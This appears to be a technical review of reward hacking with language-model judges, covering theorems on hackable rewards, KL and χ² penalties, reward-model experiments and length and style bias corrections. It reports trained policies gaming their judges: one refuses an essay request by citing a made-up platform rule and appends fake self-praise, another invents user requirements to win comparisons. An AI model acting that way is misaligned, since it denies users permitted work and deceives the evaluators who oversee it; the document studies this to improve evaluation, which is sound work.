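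Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to a neural network. A language model has far fewer weights than possible responses, so it can't adjust every probability independently, and the policies it can represent don't contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of this kind have unhackable pairs that aren't equivalent, while others have none.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem using gradients, an argument that carries over more easily to a network's weights. If a small change raises the average score and lowers average quality, the policies just before and after it form a harmful pair. At a given setting of the weights, such a change exists unless the gradient of average score or average quality is zero, or the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. With billions of weights, the directions are very unlikely to match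 exactly throughout training for any judge whose score isn't equivalent to quality.

### The theorem for finite lists

The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies. For any reward and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, there is a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. Visit counts measure how often a policy takes each action in each situation. For a model that gives one response to one prompt, they are the probabilities of its responses.

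The condition about the line corrects the original theorem, which required only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this isn't enough. Along a line, every reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant. A second reward must therefore give the same order as the first, reverse it or tie everything, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The simplest case is a list of two systems, since two points always lie on a line. The correction matters little in practice, because the points for a longer list will rarely all lie on one line.

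The three systems in the example don't lie on a line, so the corrected theorem applies to them. If the padded response scores 10/3, the judge ties the second and third systems at 1.10 and puts the first below them at 0.93. It misses one difference in quality but never ranks a worse system above a better one. The proof constructs such a reward in much the same way, by gradually changing the first reward into its opposite until two policies tie.

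The theorem guarantees that some imperfect reward is safe for the policies on the list, but not that a particular judge is. Developers have to check the judge by comparing its ranking of those policies with their actual quality. The theorem doesn't cover policies outside the list.

Ranking more systems helps less than one might expect, because the differences between n systems span at most n − 1 independent directions. For the 63 systems in the study by Gera and colleagues, the limit is 62 directions, while a language model can change in billions. Ranking existing systems also doesn't test how the judge treats a response that none of them give.

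*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proves a guarantee for a finite set of only two policies. The method corrects a hand-written reward using preferences between the behaviour of a policy trained on it and that of a reference policy. Under idealised assumptions, once further corrections stop changing the trained policy, the corrected reward and the true one are unhackable on the set containing the trained policy and the reference policy.

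In two of the simulated tasks, longer training on the corrected reward did no harm. In a third, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, performance eventually got worse. The preferences in these experiments were noisier than the proof assumes, but even without that noise, the proof wouldn't have covered the later policies.

### Whether training takes a harmful step

The theorem for continuous sets shows that a harmful step exists, but not whether training will take it or how much quality would be lost. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking.

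Training improves the third system at first because it mainly removes bad responses. By the covariance formula for the KL-penalised optimum, quality changes at a rate of g × (1 − average score), where g is the probability of the good response. The average score starts at 0.98, so this rate is initially positive. Once the average passes 1, the good response scores below average and training makes it rarer. The table shows the optimum for several penalty strengths.

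| Penalty strength β | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.800 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.801 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.737 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.541 | 1.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.140 | 1.86 |

With β = 0.5, the third system would still top the judge's leaderboard, although it would now be worse than the first system. Any β below about 5 leaves the third system worse than it started. The same judge improves the first system for any β above about 0.9, because that system has more bad responses to lose. The first system's quality peaks at 0.63, up from 0.60. The leaderboard does not show that the two systems respond differently to training.

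Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in true reward in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They mixed the true reward with a random one in varying proportions and trained agents on the mixture. Harmful steps exist wherever the true and mixed rewards aren't equivalent, but the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments. That rate depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language model judges.

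Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why some judge errors do not steer training. If the judge scores a response too high but still below the policy's average, training will generally make that response rarer. When padding scores 0.5, for example, the third system's average is 0.845, so padding becomes rarer. Other errors can help, because scoring a mediocre response too low can stop a policy from settling on it before it finds a better one.

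Errors on very rare responses also have little effect at first. For a simplified policy with one prompt, Shang and colleagues prove that if the judge is wrong only about responses that are improbable enough at the start, training on its scores gives nearly the same policy as training on the true ones. But the proof covers only a limited training time, and the maximum starting probability it allows for those responses shrinks exponentially as that time grows.

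The strength of the penalty also matters. Suppose the third system starts with 80% good responses, as before, but only 0.01% padded ones. With β = 0.25, the optimum has a quality of 0.99, so training on the biased judge works well. With β = 0.1, padded responses make up 73% of the output and quality falls to 0.27.

### Staying close to the start or to the top score

A limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy bounds the damage training can do, but it doesn't make the two rewards unhackable. The policies within the limit still contain an open set, so some steps to them are harmful. If quality lies between 0 and 1, then by Pinsker's inequality it can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. A policy with a divergence of 0.02 can lose at most 0.1.

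This protection relies on quality having a limited range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) covers scores and qualities without an upper limit. If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, a policy can reach any average score with no gain in quality, while staying almost as close to its starting point as we like. A judge with a maximum score can't cause this, and Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two public reward models.

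Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens. The padded response violates the independence assumption because only a bad response gets the bonus. Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors usually violate it too.

A different penalty can do better. Laidlaw and colleagues use the χ² divergence, which for a model giving single responses is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over responses y written by the trained policy. It penalises a large increase in a response's probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does. They prove that

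quality gain / σ_q ≥ (1/r) × [score gain / σ_S − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where σ_q and σ_S are the standard deviations of quality and score over the starting policy's responses, and r is the correlation between them, which must be positive. If the right-hand side is above zero, quality has improved. This suggests subtracting λ√χ² from the average score in training, with λ = σ_S√(1 − r²).

For the third system, r is only 0.09 and λ is 0.445. At the optimum, 82% of responses are good, 18% are padded and none are bad, so quality rises slightly to 0.82 and the score to 1.18. The KL-penalised optimum with β = 1 has almost the same score but a quality of only 0.74. However, the correlation is so weak that the χ² penalty cancels nearly all the incentive to leave the starting policy. Calculating r also requires a measure of quality, which can't be obtained from the judge's scores alone.

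Laidlaw and colleagues tested the KL and χ² penalties on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the judge. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while training with the best setting of each penalty raised it to 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². A KL penalty of the right strength can therefore make a hackable judge useful. The difference between the two penalties is within the variation between KL runs.

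Stopping early is another way to keep the policy close to where it started. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule that stops training before the true reward could fall, if the developer knows an upper limit on the angle between the true reward and the reward used in training. The rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

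Harmful pairs exist even among policies with high scores, because the policies within any fixed distance of the maximum score also contain an open set, as Skalse and colleagues prove. In the example, a policy that scores 1.9 or more gives padded responses at least 90% of the time, so its quality is at most 0.10. Replacing any remaining good responses with padded ones would still raise its score and lower its quality.

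## Judges that score alike and the models they train

The theorems show that a judge can rank systems correctly and still make a policy worse, but not how often this happens in practice. To find out, researchers can test several judges, train a copy of the same model with each, and compare the results. These experiments are small because the training is expensive, and most test the judges on pairs of responses instead of rankings of systems.

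### Nine reward models and one starting model

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared nine popular reward models. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed list of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. DPO uses the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to score each response y as β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), leaving out the constant that both responses share. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make the preferred responses score higher than the rejected ones under a Bradley–Terry model.

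The experiment had four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored all the responses. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one.
3. DPO trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs.
4. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which.

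A biased feature can get into training this way even though DPO never uses the scores directly. Suppose the 16 responses to a prompt are equally good, 48% of them have a closing summary, and the judge rewards summaries. The preferred response will almost always have a summary, and in about 55% of pairs the rejected one won't. Almost no pairs will have a summary only in the rejected response, so DPO will make summaries more common.

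Frick and colleagues also tested the reward models on 16,038 earlier Arena votes on pairs of responses from 20 existing systems. Pair accuracy is the share of these pairs, excluding ties, in which the reward model scored the voter's preferred response higher. Rank correlation is the Spearman correlation between the reward model's ranking of the 20 systems and the human ranking. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

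| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Rank correlation | Arena score of trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| none (untrained Llama) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
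| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Frick and colleagues report that rank correlation had almost no relationship with the trained models' Arena scores, and that pair accuracy predicted them best. The numbers in the table give a correlation with Arena score of −0.05 for rank correlation and 0.71 for pair accuracy. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 systems best of the nine reward models, but the model trained on it did no better than the untrained Llama. OffsetBias-8B ranked them worst, and the model trained on it gained 22 points.

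### Why a judge can rank well and choose badly

Skywork-Gemma-27B was right on only 56.6% of pairs, not much better than a coin toss. It could still rank the systems well because each system appeared in about 1,600 pairs. Over that many pairs, chance moves a system's win rate by only about one percentage point, so even a slight tendency to prefer the better system shows up in the ranking.

The same effect appears among the prompted language models that Frick and colleagues tested but did not use for training. Given the same grading prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right on 66 to 68% of pairs and reached rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. Their pair accuracy falls short of 100% partly because the voters don't always agree with one another. But a judge can make many mistakes on individual responses and still produce an almost perfect leaderboard.

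These mistakes matter more in training. The 16 responses to a prompt all came from one model, so the judge no longer had differences between systems to help it.

That doesn't prove that a biased feature was the cause. If Skywork-Gemma's errors followed no pattern that a policy could learn, its choices would teach the policy very little and the trained model would end up close to where it started, which is roughly what happened. A strong preference for some feature would probably have changed the model more. The experiment therefore shows that ranking systems and choosing training examples are different skills, but it doesn't show why Skywork-Gemma did poorly at the second.

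### Limits of the experiment

Nine reward models are very few for estimating a correlation. A 95% confidence interval around −0.05 runs from about −0.69 to 0.63, so the true relationship between ranking ability and training results could be fairly strong in either direction. The interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.08 to 0.93. Leaving out Skywork-Gemma changes the two estimates only to 0.14 and 0.65.

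A correlation can also be near zero because one of the quantities hardly varies. That doesn't seem to be the reason here, as the rank correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. The trained models' Arena scores varied less. The best and worst were 44 points apart, so the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst, and each score had a margin of error of about 10 points. The four lowest-scoring trained models can't be told apart from one another or from the untrained Llama.

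All nine runs started from the same model and used DPO, an offline method in which the responses are fixed before training begins. A bias therefore has much less opportunity to grow than under GRPO or PPO, where the judge scores new responses before each update. Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may need different qualities in a reward model.

Another problem is that Arena votes determined both the pair accuracy and the final scores. If voters and a reward model both favor long answers, that shared bias counts as quality in the experiment. Results for two of the nine reward models may reflect this. On pairs where voters had preferred the shorter response, InternLM2-7B agreed with them only 46% of the time, but the model trained with it came third. The model trained with Nemotron came last, although Nemotron agreed with voters on 63% of these pairs, more than any other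 judge in the test. Pair accuracy on the human votes predicted the final scores slightly less well after Frick and colleagues adjusted those scores for style.

Their test also included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel. It evidently just prefers longer responses, since it was right on only 6% of the pairs that the shorter response had won. Its overall pair accuracy was 59.8%, higher than that of three of the nine reward models, so a judge that uses only length can seem about as accurate as a real one. But its rank correlation was just 0.34, so here the ranking test exposed the bias better than pair accuracy did. The 20 systems presumably differed in response length in ways that didn't match their quality, which made the length bias differential. If they had all written equally long answers on average, the ranking test could have missed it.

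### What pair accuracy can show

Of the experiments that train models, only the one by Frick and colleagues tests how well judges rank systems. The others measure how often a judge picks the better of two responses (pair accuracy), or how closely its scores match a chosen standard. They can show that judges with similar accuracy train very different policies. This is only indirect evidence about biases that leave rankings intact, because judges with similar pair accuracy don't necessarily rank systems equally well. InternLM2-20B and ArmoRM-8B were within half a point of each other in pair accuracy, but their rank correlations were 0.76 and 0.89.

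The evidence is still relevant because pair accuracy keeps information about individual responses that a leaderboard averages away, so it should be the better guide to training. If even pair accuracy predicts training results poorly, there is little reason to expect a ranking to do better. Pair accuracy also has a weakness, because the two responses in a test pair often come from different systems, while a training update compares responses from one policy.

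In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the results of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on preference data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the results of picking the best of several responses, and 0.61 with the results of PPO training. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

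Testing each reward model on responses from the model about to be trained didn't reliably help. It raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for picking the best response. The quality of the test responses mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred response in each test pair was among the best available and the rejected one was mediocre, perhaps because training soon moves a policy towards responses of that kind.

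Shang and colleagues adjusted pair accuracy according to how much each error should harm training. The adjusted measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy across three families of language models, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Necessary but not sufficient

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) asked reward models to find the one good response among four, so guessing would score 25%. They also tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection, where a fixed model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. The researchers also ran PPO training with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

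The table shows five of the 17. The last two columns are based on different sets of tests, so values can be compared within each column but not between the two.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT, different training prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
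| Built on Tulu 8B SFT, low benchmark score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT, preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

A very inaccurate reward model ruined the policy. But for reward models from the same family as the policy and trained on similar prompts, raising the benchmark score from 49.8 to 68.7 made almost no difference, and the trained policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for this kind of training but does not guarantee success.

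The Llama-based reward model in the first row had the highest benchmark score and was the best of the 17 at choosing among finished responses. But PPO training with it barely improved the policy. Two other reward models built on Llama did only slightly better, and changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. A developer who picked the reward model with the highest benchmark score would have got one of the worst training results.

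It's unclear why the reward model's family matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, but they didn't test whether this explains the poor training results. Differences in reward variance, which affected training speed in experiments by Razin and colleagues, could also contribute.

One group of questions in the benchmark comes close to measuring the within-prompt spread of bias. Each question has several equally correct answers, such as one that asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and gives the correct answers similar scores. The best Llama-based reward models did better on these questions than the best Tulu-based ones, so this test didn't predict the PPO results either.

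Malik and colleagues reported each run's best intermediate result, which limits what the experiment can show about bias. If a policy improved at first and later learned to exploit a biased feature, the table would show only the improvement.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, using one of the reward models from the earlier Arena experiment, Skywork-Gemma-27B, which was then fourth on the original RewardBench leaderboard. The trained model did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the responses. But on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow precise instructions, the share of prompts where it strictly followed every instruction fell from 72.5% to 68.0%.

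### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that explain their reasoning before choosing between two responses. The judges scored almost the same on three benchmarks of pair accuracy.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | RRM-32B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: wrong reasons | RRM-32B: wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
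| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. The policy received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its response to one that another model had written in advance, and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 for a response much longer than that reference, so it couldn't win simply by writing more. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on a set of general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

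The last two columns of the table suggest an explanation. They show spurious correctness, Lai and colleagues' term for the share of a judge's correct verdicts that rest on the wrong reasons. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is cold and clinical. A judge that chooses the sympathetic response because bullet points are easy to read gets the same benchmark credit as one that chooses it for its empathy. But a policy trained on the first judge's verdicts can learn to write bullet points without the empathy.

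To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, based on the known answer or on human comments. Gemini then checked whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference. On 53 cases that people also checked, Gemini's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 against theirs (1 is perfect agreement).

The share of all verdicts that were right for the right reasons correlated with the average performance of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. For ordinary accuracy, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.38. But the comparison covers only a handful of judges, most of them versions of the same two Qwen models, and the collapse with RRM-32B probably affects it strongly.

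Smaller differences in a judge's share of right verdicts with wrong reasons predicted much less about the policy trained with it. Lai and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-14B solely to give more correct verdicts. On HelpSteer3, its share rose from 40.0% to 46.9%, but the policy trained with it averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 for the policy trained with the original.

A judge's written explanation may also differ from what determined its verdict. The results are consistent with the policy having exploited RRM-32B's wrong reasons, but Lai and colleagues don't identify which features the policy learned to produce.

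Even the successful run had mixed results. Training with Qwen3-14B raised the policy's average from 53.9 to 59.1, but all of the gain came from three conversational tests that use language models as judges. Its score on Arena-Hard, for example, rose from 26.5 to 51.0. Its scores on the five tests of mathematics, science, coding and precise instructions fell by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from preferences that the training judge shares with the judges in the conversational tests.

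### Reasoning judges and a fooled standard

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the large model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges also learned by copying gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, a process called distillation.

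Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the standard on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then trained three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and used gpt-oss-120b to score the results.

| Judge | Agreement with standard | Standard's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
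| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | failed to reach a high level |
| 4B, reasoning with distillation | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning with distillation | 89.3 | kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the standard did not predict how the standard would score the policies trained with that judge. Policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement in the table ended up with low scores from the standard, while those trained with the judge that had the lowest agreement received high scores. Every policy's score from its own training judge rose. Using larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline in the standard's scores but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

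Distilled reasoning judges can appear to solve the problem while training a policy to stop doing what users ask. Liu and colleagues found this when they read responses from the most successful policy, which started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When one user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, claiming that a platform rule prohibited it. It then wrote a line suggesting that the response had ended, followed by an assessment praising the refusal and an invented rule that banned exactly this kind of essay. All of the about 100 responses they inspected used this strategy.

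The standard, gpt-oss-120b, gave these responses high scores, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. They used its score as a stand-in for q, but that score had a large bias, which a judge that agreed closely with the standard could pass on. Self-praise was also one of the features that Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded, but here the policy discovered it without an added bonus.

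The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of a fixed reference model about 90% of the time. That put this 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. On the section with harder prompts, the policy won only 39% of the time. The two other starting models, both from the Qwen family, did not do as well on Arena-Hard after the same training.

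In a further experiment, the judge compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. A Llama policy trained with such a reasoning judge reached 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts, close to o3 on both. The policy had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request that only its own response satisfied. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked the competing response down.

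Ordinary systems presumably don't write fake rules or invent requirements, so this weakness in GPT-4.1 would have had little effect on how it ranked them. Once training had produced a system that did, the weakness raised that system's scores much more than the others'.

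## Measuring and correcting the bias for a ranking and for a reward

A developer can measure how much a judge favours a feature without knowing the true quality of any response. The method is to edit a response so that only the feature changes, score both versions and subtract:

S(edited) − S(original) = change in q + change in b + noise

If the edit leaves quality unchanged, the first term is zero, and averaging over many pairs removes the noise. The average must use signed differences, because noise alone would make the average absolute difference positive. Any constant that the judge adds to every score cancels and so can't be measured this way, but neither a ranking nor a training update depends on it.

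In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) made such edits to the answers for 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. Seven judges scored the original and edited versions from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change in score for one judge, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Edit | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Claim that the response has been carefully revised | +0.78 |
| Add a few filler phrases | +0.16 |
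| Label the response as GPT-4's | +0.01 |
| Label it as GPT-2's | −0.38 |
| Claim that most reviewers found it helpful | −0.46 |
| Claim that most reviewers found it unhelpful | −1.56 |

The claim about helpful reviews lowered the score, so guessing the direction of a bias isn't safe. The effect can also depend on the prompt. Claiming careful revision added 0.41 points on school maths problems and 1.15 on graduate-level science questions, so a developer should measure a bias on the prompts used in training.

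The method fails if the edit changes quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik had five judges compare pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. Scores ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formatted versions may have been easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Most of the preference therefore seems to be bias, though 30 pairs is a small sample.

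### From edited pairs to two spreads

For a leaderboard or a training run, the feature bias of a response is its score minus the score of the same response with the feature edited out. It is zero if the response never had the feature.

- For a leaderboard, average the feature bias over each system's responses. The standard deviation of these averages across systems is the between-system spread.
- For training, have the policy answer each prompt several times and take the variance of the feature bias among the answers to each prompt. The square root of the average variance is the within-prompt spread.

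Noise inflates the second number more, because that number doesn't average over all of a system's responses. If one reading of a response has noise variance v and each version gets k readings, the difference has noise variance 2v/k. The developer should subtract this before taking the square root.

Systems X, Y and Z have qualities of 7.0, 6.5 and 6.0 and write summaries on 48%, 52% and 50% of prompts. They show how much the two spreads can differ. The table assumes that X is equally likely to write a summary on every prompt and that the score has no upper limit.

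| Bonus for a summary | Rank correlation with quality | Between-system spread | Within-prompt spread of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.20 | 6.0 |

Rank correlation stays at 1 in all three rows because the between-system spread is too small to outweigh the gaps in quality, and because averaging hides the within-prompt spread.

The same measurements can predict whether training will initially increase the feature. The average feature bias grows at a rate equal to its covariance with the judge's score, by the covariance formula for the KL-penalised optimum. The feature bias and the score are both observable, so this prediction doesn't require measuring quality. The two must come from separate readings of each response, because shared noise would raise the covariance.

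### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval was a widely used leaderboard in 2024. Each system answered 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compared its answers with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. A system's score was its win rate against the baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the ranking by win rate and the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, across 38 systems.

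They then varied only the length of the answers by adding an instruction to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the effect on win rates before and after correcting for length.

| System | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Verbose | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
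| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate varied by 41 percentage points depending on one added instruction, even though the leaderboard agreed closely with human voters. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a concise answer could leave out something useful.

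The correction is a logistic regression fitted to the judge's verdicts. For system m, baseline b and prompt x, it assumes

log-odds that m wins = (θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

- θₘ − θ_b is the difference in strength between the system and the baseline.
- ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less. φₘ measures how much length affects the verdicts on this system.
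- γₓ is the difficulty of the prompt, and ψₘ − ψ_b lets it affect the system and the baseline differently.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated each win rate as if both answers had been equally long. The range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates shrank from 41 points to about 10, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena rose to 0.98. The improvement in correlation is less certain (p = 0.07) than the reduction in range.

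Open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback lost the most places. One dropped eight places as its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while an older version of GPT-4 with short answers gained 20 places. Dubois and colleagues note that this fits the hypothesis that developers of open models had exploited the judge's preference for length. If so, training had made the length bias differ more between models, as it did with summaries in the case of X and V.

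The correction can be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalising large values of φₘ reduced this to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that, even without truncating answers, changing the requested length moved the corrected win rate of a model trained to obey length limits between 23% and 29%.

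### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar regression to the human votes on Chatbot Arena. The regression included the strengths of the two systems, the lengths of their responses, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each style feature, it used the difference between the two responses' values divided by the sum of those values, so 40 words against 20 counted as a much larger difference than 520 against 500.

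Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because responses with lists tend to be longer. A coefficient can therefore include the effect of a feature that the regression omits. With all four features included, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

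LMSYS warns that length may also correlate with real quality. Explaining the reasoning makes a response longer and may make it better, so removing the effect of length can also remove some of the effect of quality. More votes would not solve this, because comparisons measure only apparent quality. Pairs of responses edited to differ in length but not content could help, because they show how much preference for length remains.

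The list of features has also had to grow. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emojis and emotional tone after newer models became more expressive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two more additions in May 2026, after the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. In these comparisons, voters favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. In August 2025, Arena stopped using style control by default on its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there.

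### Bias-bounded evaluation

Bias-bounded evaluation doesn't estimate the direction of a bias. Instead, it limits how much a chosen kind of edit can change the published scores. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, describe three steps:

1. Edit responses in ways that shouldn't matter, such as changing their formatting, and measure the root-mean-square change in the judge's scores, Δ.
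2. Shrink all the scores towards a central value, which shrinks Δ by the same factor.
3. Add random noise, with its size chosen so that the following guarantee holds.

If M(D) is the resulting list of scores and M(D′) is the list after a random edit to one response, then

P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

where the bars measure the overall distance between the two lists. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the proof requires Δ to be below about 0.035 after shrinking. That can mean compressing the scores a great deal.

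With these settings, the rankings from four judges on the Arena-Hard benchmark kept a 61% to 99% correlation with their original rankings, depending on the judge and the kind of bias. The procedure therefore preserves most of the original order, but this doesn't show that the new order is more accurate. If a bias distorted the original ranking, a 99% correlation would mean that most of the error remained.

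### When a corrected score becomes a reward

Some of these corrections have no effect when applied to a reward. Suppose a leaderboard subtracts 0.48 points from system X's average to cancel its summary bonus. Subtracting 0.48 from the score of each of X's responses during training would have no effect, because the group baseline removes any constant. Adjusting for a judge's severity has no effect for the same reason. Length-controlled AlpacaEval also corrects each system's win rate, not the scores of individual responses. Dubois and colleagues suggest that their method could be adapted for training, but didn't test this.

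Bias-bounded scores would have a similar problem with GRPO. Shrinking the scores reduces the bias and the differences in quality by the same factor, and GRPO enlarges both again when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The added noise would slow learning, but on average the scores would still favour the same responses. Feuer and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the fixed set of responses they judged and the kinds of edit they tested, whereas a policy generates new responses after every update.

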